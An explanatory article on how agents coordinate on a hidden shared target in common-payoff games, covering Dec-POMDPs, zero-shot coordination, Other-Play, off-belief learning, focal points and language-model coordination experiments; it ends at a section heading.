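# Coordinating on a hidden shared target: agents that learn from rewards and joint history

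## What it means to coordinate on a target that no one can see

Game theorists and machine-learning researchers study problems in which several agents share one reward and earn it only if they act together on a target that at least one of them cannot see. The target may be an action, a goal or a number. Nobody announces it, so the agents have to work it out from their rewards or from watching each other act, often with a partner they have never met.

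Rescue robots are a common illustration. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a scenario in which robots from different parts of the world arrive at an earthquake site, though their builders never planned for them to work together. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same scenario, but each robot has slightly different sensors, so the robots may not agree on what the situation is. Most research uses much smaller problems, with levers, signals or numbers, because researchers can then see why a team failed.

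### One reward for everyone

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict and nobody has a reason to bluff or bargain. The players can still do badly, as a game with five levers shows.

Two players face the same five levers, numbered 1 to 5. One lever is the target for the whole game. Neither player knows which one, so at the start each lever has a 1/5 probability of being the target. In every round, the two players each pull one lever at the same time. Both get a reward of 1 if they both pulled the target, and 0 otherwise.

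If the players agree beforehand to both pull lever 1, then both pull lever 2, and so on, they find the target in round 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, which takes (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/5 = 3 rounds on average. If they agree on nothing and each pulls at random, the chance that both hit the target in a given round is 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, so they take 25 rounds on average. The players know the same amount about the levers in both cases, so the 22-round difference comes from the lack of agreement.

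The agreed order is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if all players use it. The game has a symmetry in that relabeling the levers leaves it unchanged, so all 120 possible orders of the five levers are equally good under the rules. This makes a private plan risky. If each player picks an order at random and keeps repeating it, the target sits at the same place in both orders one time in five. Otherwise, the two players never pull it together, however long they play. Two players who repeat different orders do worse than two who pull at random.

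Players can also get stuck. If lever 4 is the target and both players have settled on lever 2, neither can do better by switching alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that the best joint plan in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, but that an equilibrium can fall short of the best plan by any amount.

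### Rounds, histories and the standard model

The lever game is a multi-stage game, in which the same partners play several rounds and can use earlier results to guide later choices. Textbooks usually assume that every player sees all past actions before the next round begins. Battigalli (2025), in *Multistage Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, keeps that assumption but leaves players unsure of the payoffs and has them update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. Many games with hidden targets drop the assumption, so each player can use only the part they can see of the joint history, the record of the players' past actions and results.

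The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In words, it describes a team with a shared reward in which each agent sees only part of the situation and must act on what it alone has seen. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build it from nine ingredients, which one can write (with Z for the observation probabilities) as

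⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Oᵢ}, Z, b₀, T⟩.

N is the set of agents and S the set of possible states of the world. Agent i chooses actions from Aᵢ and receives observations from Oᵢ. P gives the probability of the next state after a joint action, R gives the common reward, Z gives the probability of each set of observations, b₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and T is the index of the last step. A policy πᵢ is a rule that turns agent i's own history of actions and observations into a choice of action, possibly a random one. The goal is to find the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) with the highest expected total reward, J(π) = E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T].

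The lever game can be written this way with two agents, five states (one for each possible target) and five actions per agent. The state never changes, b₀ gives every state probability 1/5, and R is 1 when both actions match the state. The hidden target is the part of the state that the players do not observe. Treutlein and colleagues' histories contain only actions and observations, so a player can learn the reward only by receiving it as an observation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) includes rewards in the history directly. The designer of the game chooses whether players see their rewards.

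A probability for each state sums up everything a lone agent needs from its past, but not everything each of two agents needs. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two rescuers are looking for someone trapped behind one of two doors, which are equally likely at the outset. Each rescuer privately gets a signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and then enters one door. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one, and they incur a penalty if they choose different doors. A lone rescuer scoring 10 or −10 should follow the signal, but whether two rescuers should do so depends on the penalty. If they follow their signals, they are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04, and split with probability 0.32. With a penalty of 20, their expected score is 6.4 − 0.4 − 6.4 = −0.4, and they do better by ignoring the signals and always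 entering the same door, which has an expected score of 0. With a penalty of 2, following the signals has an expected score of 5.36. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but neither rescuer knows what the other has seen and will therefore do.

### Why a reward of zero is ambiguous

In a single-player version of the lever game, the player earns the reward by pulling the target lever. If the player pulls lever 3 and gets nothing, the probability that lever 3 is the target drops from 0.20 to 0.

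Now put the partner back, out of sight and pulling at random. The player pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. Either lever 3 is the wrong lever, or it is the right one and the partner was pulling something else. Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations. If lever 3 is the target, a zero comes up whenever the partner pulls one of the other four levers, which has probability 0.80. If lever 3 is not the target, a zero is certain. So

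P(lever 3 is the target | zero) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.16/0.96 ≈ 0.167.

After one failed round, lever 3's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.167 and that of each other lever rises to about 0.208, so an agent learns very little from it. If the partner keeps pulling at random, lever 3's probability drops below 0.1 only after four failures on that lever, and after ten it is still about 0.026.

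How much a player learns from a zero depends on what the player knows about the partner. If the partner pulls lever 3 with probability q, the formula becomes 0.20(1 − q)/(1 − 0.20q). At q = 1 the zero rules out the lever, as in the game for one, and at q = 0 it carries no information. The shared sweep works so well because each player knows which lever the other is pulling, so every failure eliminates a lever.

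Seeing the partner's pull removes the ambiguity. If the partner also pulled lever 3, lever 3 is not the target. If the partner pulled something else, the round gave no information about the target, and lever 3's probability stays at 0.20. A player who cannot see the partner's pull has to use 0.167, the average of the probabilities in these two cases, weighted by how likely each case is after a zero.

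In games where the right action is rewarded only some of the time, chance is another possible explanation for a reward of zero. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) notes that independent learners, which see neither the actions nor the rewards of other agents, cannot always tell whether rewards vary because the environment is random or because a teammate is experimenting.

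### What the players cannot see, and what they learn afterwards

"Hidden" has several meanings in this literature. In the lever game, the hidden target is the action that earns the reward. Sometimes one player knows that action and the other does not. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a ten-round game called Ad-Hoc Conventions, in which one player sees which of two levers gives the reward and can show the partner a square or a circle. The partner sees the shape and guesses the lever. The target is hidden only from the partner, but neither player knows at the start how the other will connect shapes to levers. In a harder version, the first player presses a button that produces one of the shapes, without seeing which one.

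Other games hide only the partner's next action. The game in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) also has five levers, but any lever gives a reward as long as both players pull it. The partner repeats a fixed pattern of five pulls, which the learning agent has to discover. A reward of zero always means that the partner pulled a different lever. Hayler and colleagues' Permuted Levers is a related game in which each player sees the levers under a private, scrambled numbering, so "lever 1" can refer to a different lever for each player.

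The partner's goal can be hidden too. The partner may be fetching one of several tools or chasing one of several animals, and an agent must find out which in order to help. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) describes a method that measures, for each candidate task, how far the partner's actions fall short of the best way of doing it. A partner walking away from the hammer is probably not fetching it. Anwar and colleagues also hide part of the game itself. Each agent sees its own noisy copy of the rules and payoffs, and the agents share only the knowledge of how the noise arises. They show that one can include this uncertainty in the state of a larger Dec-POMDP, much as the unknown lever was part of the state above.

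Feedback varies independently of all this. A player may learn only the reward, the reward and the partner's actions, or only the partner's actions. Stone and colleagues describe a game of the second kind, in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling arms and both see every pull and its reward. The teacher knows what reward each of the three arms gives, while the learner does not and can pull only the two worse arms.

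| Game | What a player cannot see | What the player learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Five levers, one target | The rewarding lever and the partner's pull | Reward only |
| Lever patterns (Charakorn and colleagues) | The partner's next pull | Reward only |
| Teacher and learner (Stone and colleagues) | What the arms pay (the learner only) | Reward and the partner's actions |
| Recognising a task (Mirsky and colleagues) | The partner's goal | The partner's actions, without reward |

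The studies of hidden targets differ in what they hide and in what they let players observe, which limits how far a result from one applies to another. For example, an agent that interprets its partner's behavior well in Charakorn and colleagues' game has never had to determine whether the lever itself was wrong.

### Familiar partners and strangers

Most learning agents in this field use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. Researchers usually train a team's members together. A self-play test pairs an agent with the partner or copy it trained with, while a cross-play test pairs it with an agent from a separate training run.

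Self-play and cross-play can give opposite results. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run ends with both agents always sending 0, and another ends with both always sending 1, so both pairs get a perfect score. But an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0, even though training succeeded in both runs. Where the two roles differ, Hayler and colleagues average over both ways of assigning them. If A₁ is agent A's policy for role 1, and so on, the cross-play score is ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]. Language models that play straight from a written description have no training run for the game, so for them Hayler and colleagues use "self-play" to mean two instances of the same model with the same prompt.

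Cross-play can be easier or harder depending on which agents are paired. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes between pairing agents from different runs of the same training method and pairing agents trained by different methods. A good score within one method does not show that its agents can work with agents trained by other methods.

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that works well in a team of unfamiliar agents. Mirsky and colleagues list its assumptions: the agent had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they work, and they all share an objective. The teammates may be old programs that nobody can update, and they may not know they are in a team.

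Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they coordinate when first paired, without further training. The agents' designers can agree on a learning rule in advance, but each then trains an agent alone, and they cannot compare results before the agents meet. Hu and colleagues ask which rule the designers should choose, and propose Other-Play, a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary labels.

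Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. This seems to overlook that an agent's better choice also depends on whether its partner has prepared to meet a stranger. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine, independently in each training run. An agent paired with one of these should also pick one of the nine, and it will match about one time in nine. But if both designers know that the other is preparing for a stranger, both can have their agents choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

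Researchers also disagree about whether a zero-shot agent may adapt during play. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* and the survey by Mirsky and colleagues both rule out adaptation, while Treutlein and colleagues expect good agents to form conventions within an episode (a single run of the game). Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish a policy from the behaviour it produces. A fixed policy can include a rule such as "if the last pull failed, try the next lever", which makes the agent act differently with different partners. Meta-reinforcement learning uses such policies, training an agent over many tasks or partners so that it learns to adapt within a single episode.

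### When both players are learning

A partner with fixed habits is comparatively easy to deal with. Garrido-Merchán proves that if the other players' policies never change and depend only on the current state, averaging over their actions gives an ordinary one-player problem, whose solution is the best response to those players. If a partner privately tracks something, such as its place in a sweep, that information becomes another hidden part of the state. This makes the problem harder, but the problem still does not change over time.

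When two agents learn at the same time, each changes the problem the other is trying to solve. Suppose lever 4 is the target. Player A's average reward for pulling it equals the probability that player B pulls it too, which is 0.2 while B pulls at random. But B is also getting mostly zeros from lever 4 and may start to avoid it. If B's probability drops to 0.05, A's past rewards overstate the lever's current value by a factor of four. If B settles on lever 4 instead, they greatly understate it. Either way, A's estimate reflects how B used to behave, and B has the same problem with A. Researchers call this non-stationarity. The proof that ordinary trial-and-error learning settles on the best policy assumes a fixed problem, so it no longer applies.

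Experimenting makes coordination even harder, because each learner must sometimes try unpromising actions and its teammates see only the result. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the probability that at least one of n agents is experimenting in a given round as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is each agent's probability of experimenting. At ε = 0.1, this happens in 19% of rounds with two agents and 65% with ten.

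Charakorn and colleagues train their agent only with partners whose behaviour is fixed, so the learning problem doesn't change during training. Agents trained this way could coordinate with one another, and with unseen partners trained by other methods, even though they had never practised with a partner that adapted.

### A new partner and a new task

Suppose a player has learned the sweep from lever 1 to lever 5 with a partner who does the same. We can test whether the player has learned anything more general in two quite different ways.

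Suppose a player who sweeps from lever 1 up to lever 5 gets a new partner who sweeps from lever 5 down to lever 1. They now meet only at lever 3, so they succeed only if that is the target, which happens one time in five. The player is still right about the levers but wrong about what the partner will do. A player who pulled levers at random would eventually succeed with either the old partner or the new one, in 23 rounds on average, so a slow method can work better with an unfamiliar partner than a fast one.

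The other is to keep the old partner and change the task. With seven levers instead of five, a player who has learned to sweep finds the target in 4 rounds on average, while a player who has only memorised five pulls never reaches levers 6 and 7. The reward might also change to require the two players to pull neighbouring levers. The partner is then as predictable as before, but the player has to learn which lever to pull in response.

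Training can prepare an agent for changing partners but not for changing rules, or the reverse. Meta-reinforcement learning began with single agents practising on a range of tasks. Charakorn and colleagues vary the partners instead and keep the rules of each game fixed, so their agent gets no practice with changing rules. An unseen partner, whose behaviour did not appear in training, may also be more or less strange. A partner with a new pattern of five pulls is less strange than one who follows no pattern. In 2022, Mirsky and colleagues still listed generalisation to new teammates as a crucial open problem.

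Stone and colleagues' original test varies both the task and the team. Each trial draws a task and a competent team at random, then replaces one team member with the candidate agent. The candidate with the higher total score over many trials counts as the better teammate. This fairly measures overall usefulness, but a low score does not show whether the candidate misread its partners or misunderstood the tasks. To find out, an experimenter has to hold either the team or the task fixed while changing the other.

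## Theory: repeated play when the players share no labels

The sweep from lever 1 to lever 5 works only if both players number the levers the same way, and strangers may not. Game theorists have worked out how well two players can do when they share no labels, only the structure of the game and the history of play.

### How the past tells identical actions apart

*Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) analyses repeated games in which players have identical preferences but face several equally good ways to coordinate. In the simplest case, the lever game changes so that any lever rewards both players if they pull it in the same round. Each player's hidden target is then the lever their partner will pull next. Before round 1 the levers are all alike, so no rule can ensure that both players choose the same one. After round 1, each player can distinguish the lever they pulled,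 the lever their partner pulled, and the levers nobody has pulled.

As Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Haller and Crawford allow only "attainable" strategies. A player must treat actions symmetrically if nothing distinguishes them, so each player's first choice is random. Players in indistinguishable positions must also use the same strategy. Among the attainable strategies, the players adopt those with the highest total reward. With three actions, players who match in round 1 repeat that action for the rest of the game. If they miss, each rules out both of the actions just taken. The remaining action is the same for both, so they match from round 2 onwards.

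Haller and Crawford describe players as using a precedent as a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. In some of their examples, players take an inferior action early on in the hope of creating a precedent they can use later. In a long game, the gains from later coordination can outweigh the loss from one poor round.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, give an exact test of whether two choices are still equivalent. They are equivalent if renaming the choices, and swapping the players if necessary, can put one choice in the other's place while leaving the payoffs and the whole history unchanged. A strategy that ignores names must give equivalent choices equal probability.

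A history can also single out too many levers. Suppose player 1 pulls lever A and then B, while player 2 pulls B and then C. Each of these three levers now has a unique history, so the players could meet at any of them in round 3, but they still need a convention for choosing one.

### Ten rounds with five levers

Two players face five equal levers for ten rounds, as in Hayler and colleagues' Permuted Levers. The reward in each round is 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise, and each player sees the partner's pull afterwards. The players share no numbering of the levers, and nothing marks either of them as the leader.

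In round 1 both pull at random, so they match with probability 1/5. If they do, they keep pulling that lever and score 10.

After a miss, two of the levers have been touched and three have not. If both players stay put, they miss again, and if both move to their partner's lever, they swap places and also miss. If each tosses a coin to choose between the two touched levers, they have an even chance of matching. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this the wait-or-move protocol.

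The alternative is to pull one of the three untouched levers at random. The chance of a match is only 1/3, which looks worse. But a second miss uses up two more levers and leaves exactly one that nobody has touched. Both players can single it out, so they are certain to match in round 3. The expected score is

1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × (1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 8) = 2 + 4/5 × 25/3 = 26/3 ≈ 8.67.

The first match comes in round 1 with probability 3/15, round 2 with probability 4/15 and round 3 with probability 8/15, so it takes 2⅓ rounds on average. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no other label-free rule for five choices is as fast.

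Their theorem is about waiting time, but a short argument covers the ten-round score too. Nine rounds remain after the first miss, and round 2 can go three ways:

- If both players pull untouched levers, they expect 25/3 ≈ 8.33 from there on.
- If one pulls an untouched lever and the other a touched one, they miss. The newly touched lever now stands out, so they can match in all eight remaining rounds and score 8.
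- If both return to the touched levers, they match with probability 1/2 at best, for a score of 9. Otherwise they are back where they were with eight rounds left. No rule gives them better than an even chance in the next round, so they can expect at most (8 + 7)/2 = 7.5. The average of 9 and 7.5 is 8.25.

Any plan for round 2 yields some average of these three results, so none beats 8.33. Players who toss coins until they match would score about 8.40 over the whole game.

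Now suppose the players know who leads and who follows. After a miss, the leader repeats the first pull and the follower moves to that lever. They match by round 2 at the latest, and the expected score is

1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × 9 = 9.2.

Without shared lever names, no players can expect to score more than 9.2 points, because they can expect at most 1/5 of a point from the first round and 9 points from the other nine. Knowing the roles adds 8/15 of a point to the expected score, which is the probability that players without roles need a third round to match. With a shared numbering of the levers, the players could score all 10 points.

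The number of levers matters in an odd way. The table gives Kuusisto and Rönnholm's results for players without roles.

| Levers | Fastest rule on average | Average rounds to a match | Earliest round by which a match can be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wait or move | 2 | None |
| 3 | Untouched levers | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | Many rules tie | 2.5 | None |
| 5 | Untouched levers | 2.33 | 3 |
| 6 | Wait or move | 2.67 | None |
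| 7 | Wait or move | 2.71 | 4, using untouched levers |

Each time the players miss on untouched levers, they use up two of them. An odd number of levers eventually leaves one for both to choose, but an even number leaves none, so no rule can guarantee a match. With six or more levers, the coin toss is faster on average than searching the untouched ones. But it doesn't guarantee a match either, because two computers running the same pseudorandom number generator could change levers in the same rounds for ever.

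### When several rules are equally good

Goyal and Janssen doubt that rational players can learn to coordinate in this way without some prior convention. Suppose two players choose between two levers at random until they match, say on the left one. They could then both stay on the left, or both alternate between right and left, and the two plans earn exactly the same. If one player follows the first plan and the other follows the second, they mismatch on the next round. They could not have foreseen this from the history, because any finite run of matches is compatible with infinitely many continuations.

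The objection is weaker with five levers. After a match, nothing singles out one of the other four levers for both players, so repeating is the only way to be sure of matching again. Goyal and Janssen accept that the best strategy is unique with three actions, and with five under a condition on how heavily the players discount later rewards. It is not unique with two, four or more than five actions. Players are more likely to match in round 1 with two levers than with five, but two levers leave more room for disagreement afterwards.

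Even repeating an action requires the players to agree on what counts as the same action. In an example Goyal and Janssen adapt from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, one player's word for an action refers, in the other player's language, to a different action after a certain date. After that date, each player does what they consider the same thing as before, but their actions no longer match, and each can say the other changed. The example is contrived, but all the calculations above assume that such cases don't occur.

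Bayesian learning does not remove the need for a convention either. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other correctly, provided their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Goyal and Janssen construct a player whose beliefs violate this condition. The player expects the partner to choose right for a while and then left forever, and in every round thinks the partner will probably switch now. If the partner always chooses right, the player keeps choosing left and they never meet. Players need suitable beliefs before they start, and Goyal and Janssen regard those beliefs as a convention too.

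Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, finds the same regress in games where players randomise first and then use the outcome to assign roles. When their interests coincide completely, many ways of reading the outcome are equally good, and choosing among them is another coordination problem. A slight conflict of interest often leaves just one best convention, but a common-payoff game has no such conflict. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2014), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, suggest that players settle on strategies that are both efficient and simple, and their experiments support much of that theory. Simplicity would favour staying on the left lever over alternating, but only if both players find the same things simple.

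### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues build the idea of ignoring labels into the training of learning agents. Ordinary self-play searches for the joint policy with the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts. Since both parts come out of one training run, they can share any arbitrary choice at no cost. Other-Play maximises a different quantity:

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))].

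Here φ is a symmetry of the game, meaning a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves rewards and all probabilities unchanged. The term φ(π²) is player 2's policy written in the new labels, and E_φ averages over all symmetries with equal weight. In practice, the training program draws a separate random relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode. Each agent therefore practises with a partner that plays the same kind of strategy but may have made its arbitrary choices differently.

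For example, in the ten-lever game, nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. If the policy is for both players to pull a particular lever that pays 1, a random relabelling moves the partner to any of the nine with equal probability, so the policy is worth 1/9 ≈ 0.11. No relabelling can move the tenth lever, because no other lever pays 0.9, so a policy of pulling it is worth 0.9. Mixing the two policies doesn't help. If both players pick one of the nine with probability p, and the tenth otherwise, their expected payoff is p²/9 + 0.9(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0. The tenth lever would remain the best choice at any payoff above 1/9.

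When Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with either kind of partner. The tenth lever plays the same role as the last untouched lever in the ten-round game, but its payoff distinguishes it before anyone has moved.

Hu and colleagues also argued that Other-Play is the best rule two designers could adopt together, and that neither would gain by switching. Their argument assumes that Other-Play has a single best policy to find.

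### The label-free coordination problem

Treutlein and colleagues turned the designers' situation into an exact problem and found that the assumption can fail. In their label-free coordination game the players are the designers, and a strategy is a learning algorithm. Each designer receives a copy of the same Dec-POMDP with randomly changed labels, trains a joint policy on it, and keeps only the part for one player. The parts then play together in the original game. The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm σ that, if every designer uses it, maximises

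U(σ) = E[J(π₁⁽¹⁾, π₂⁽²⁾)],

where π₁⁽¹⁾ is player 1's part of the first designer's policy and π₂⁽²⁾ is player 2's part of the second designer's, both translated back into the original labels.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. A round pays 1 for a match and −1 for a miss, and the players see each other's first pull. Both must pull at random in round 1. After a miss they pull at random again. After a match they can both repeat or both switch, and either way they match a second time. Each plan is worth

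½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 0.5,

and both are optimal for Other-Play. But an agent that repeats and an agent that switches always lose the second round after winning the first, so together they expect ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −0.5. If half of all training runs produce each plan, separately trained agents average 0. This is Goyal and Janssen's objection again, now as a fault in an algorithm. Other-Play applies one relabelling to the whole episode, so it can prevent an arbitrary choice of lever but not an arbitrary choice between repeating and switching.

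The fault also appeared in training. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies for each of two games, and in the two-lever game Other-Play learned both plans equally well. They then added a tie-breaking rule that uses a neural network with fixed random weights to assign a number to each possible history. The designer trains several policies and chooses the one whose histories have the highest average number. Choosing from up to 32 policies in this way brought separately trained agents close to the best possible score. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule solves the label-free coordination problem.

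They nevertheless reject it as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because the designers have to share the network's random weights, which are as arbitrary as an agreement to pull lever 4. They propose letting designers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, and they admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. A preference for simple policies might count as an idea.

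Roles cause a similar difficulty. Hu and colleagues' symmetries relabel actions but do not swap the players. In the ten-round game with five levers, their version of Other-Play would therefore accept both "player 1 leads" and "player 2 leads" as best policies, each scoring 9.2. If each training run settled on a leader at random, half of the pairs from different runs would agree on the leader and score 9.2. In the other half, both agents would lead or both would follow, so they would never match unless they matched in round 1, and they would average 2. The overall average would be 5.6, far below the 8.67 that players without roles can reach. Treutlein and colleagues' version of Other-Play also swaps the players, which removes this problem when the players are interchangeable.

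Tie-breaking does not remove the arbitrary choice when an irrelevant detail distinguishes the agents. In Treutlein and colleagues' second game, one agent has an extra task in the last round that is unrelated to the earlier rounds. This makes the agents distinguishable, so under the best Other-Play policy, one designated agent switches levers after a first miss. Treutlein and colleagues consider that choice arbitrary and would prefer both agents to pull at random again. No tie-breaking rule can select the random policy, because it scores lower than the policies that tie for best.

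### Off-belief learning

In a game with equal levers, the only thing a player doesn't know is which lever the partner will pull next. When one player also has private information, the partner has to infer it from that player's actions, and the two can develop arbitrary codes for conveying it. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduces a training method that prevents such codes.

The method starts from a fixed base policy π₀. As *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes it, each agent assumes that its co-players followed π₀ up to the present moment and will play optimally from now on. Given its own history τ, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

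Σ_h P(h | τ, π₀) × Q(h, a).

The sum is over the full histories h consistent with what the agent has seen. P is the probability of each history if everyone had followed π₀, and Q is the expected reward from action a if everyone follows the newly trained policy afterwards. If π₀ picks actions at random, the agent infers nothing from its partner's choice of action and considers only the action's literal effects, such as a fact it revealed.

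A small game called Cat & Dog shows the consequences. Alice sees whether there is a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch a light on or leave it off with no penalty, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob sees the light, and also the animal if the wall is gone. He can name the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or pass for 0.5. Two agents that train together can use "light on means cat" and get 10, but two strangers with opposite codes get −10.

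An off-belief agent playing Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. Cat and dog therefore remain equally likely to him, and a guess has an expected reward of 0, so he passes for 0.5. Alice can expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the wall, so she removes the wall. The players need no agreed code, and the result does not depend on the training run. *Off-Belief Learning* proves that a given base policy always leads to the same trained policy, so the method avoids the ties that cause problems in Other-Play.

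The same assumption is a handicap over several rounds. Ad-Hoc Conventions, the ten-round game with two shapes and two levers, is a repeated version of Cat & Dog with the same rewards. A pair that reveals the correct lever every time earns 5 × 10 = 50. A pair could instead gamble on the first shape, for an expected reward of 0. Both players then learn from the result which lever that shape stood for, and they can use the other shape for the other lever. If they keep to this code, they earn 10 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 90 in total. An off-belief agent with a random base policy treats every earlier shape as random, so it learns nothing from the first round about what the next shape means. Hayler and colleagues conclude that it would discard any convention formed during play and keep to the safe option. Haller and Crawford's players improve only through such precedents.

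Training can relax the assumption in steps. A level-1 agent uses a random base policy, a level-2 agent uses the level-1 policy as its base, and so on. Researchers have measured the effect in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give a limited number of hints and share a score of up to 25. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), average self-play scores rise from 21.09 at level 1 to 24.16 at level 5. Level-1 agents from separate training runs score 20.90 together, close to their self-play score, which fits the uniqueness proof. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) measures how far agents go beyond the literal content of hints, and reports a rise from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. Most of the gain in score comes with the first step away from purely literal play.

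### Focal points use the labels

People often solve such problems by doing what Other-Play forbids. Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced focal points, asked where two people who had lost each other in New York would go to meet. Every meeting place has the same payoff, but some come to mind first. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match one time in a hundred, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

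Aharon and colleagues describe a focal point as the equilibrium with the highest salience, a score for how much an option stands out. A focal point may be unique, central or extreme, or have some cultural meaning. Salience guarantees coordination only if the players have the same scores and break ties the same way.

Even imperfect agreement on which lever to choose raises the chance of a match. Suppose the five levers did carry shared numbers, and each player chose lever 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The chance of a match in round 1 would be 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, twice that of players who ignore the numbers. A method that treats the levers as interchangeable gives up this advantage, but its performance does not suffer when the partner attaches different meanings to the labels.

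Hayler and colleagues found examples of both outcomes when they had language models write complete strategies as computer programs. In one signalling game, two opposite codes each earn 10 and a safe option earns 8. Strategies from different models coordinated almost perfectly on one code, because the models all matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. Methods that ignore labels choose the safe option and earn 8. But the alphabetical convention is fragile, because translation can change the order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

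Labels and payoffs can also favor different choices. In another of their games, one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever carries a big red arrow. The models could coordinate on either lever if they all preferred the same one. But Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, and other models switched between the two.

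### Finding the symmetries

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and Hu and colleagues assume that the designers already have one. For five equal levers, the list is the 120 ways of reordering them, but in general it is hard to compute. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes, a problem with no known fast general method.

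Players can get round this by using a rule that works well without the list. One such rule is to toss a coin between one's own first choice and a choice that matches the partner's first choice. Kuusisto and Rönnholm show that in any two-player game where each round is either won or lost, this rule takes at most 3 − 2p rounds on average to win, where p is the probability that random play wins the first round. The bound holds whatever the game's symmetries are.

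Researchers have also tried to find symmetries automatically or to do without them. In 2021, Kalesha Bullard and colleagues worked on identifying them from the game itself. In 2025, Darius Muglich and colleagues proposed using relabellings that preserve the reward a policy can expect, a looser requirement than leaving every part of the game unchanged. Johannes Forkel and colleagues argued in the same year that agents learn to respect the symmetries if training strongly rewards them for keeping their choices random. Such policies are "equivariant", meaning that if the levers change places, the policy's choices change places with them. Hayler and colleagues credit this line of work with scores above 24 in Hanabi between separately trained agents. Level-1 off-belief agents scored lower, so agents can apparently avoid arbitrary codes without taking every action literally.

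### What the players must already share

All the calculations above assume common knowledge of the game, which means that both players know the rules and payoffs, both know that the other knows them, and so on. A small error in this knowledge can make the agents do worse than chance. If the two designers' copies of the ten-lever game show the 0.9 lever in different places, each agent pulls the lever that stands out in its own copy, and they score 0. Choosing at random would have given them a 1/10 chance of a match. Anwar and colleagues do not assume common knowledge.

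Each player must also know how the other reasons. If, after a first miss with five levers, one player searches the untouched levers and the other tosses a coin between the two touched ones, they keep missing until one of them changes approach. Either rule works well when both players use it. In that sense the players still need prior agreement, but on a rule rather than a lever. This is still progress, since they can reuse a rule in games they have never seen.

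Haller and Crawford's players see and remember every past action. If they saw only their rewards, a player who missed would know that the partner had pulled one of the other four levers, but not which one. The player couldn't tell which levers had not been pulled, so the players couldn't follow the rule that earns 8.67.

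## Theory: learning rules that use only the rewards received

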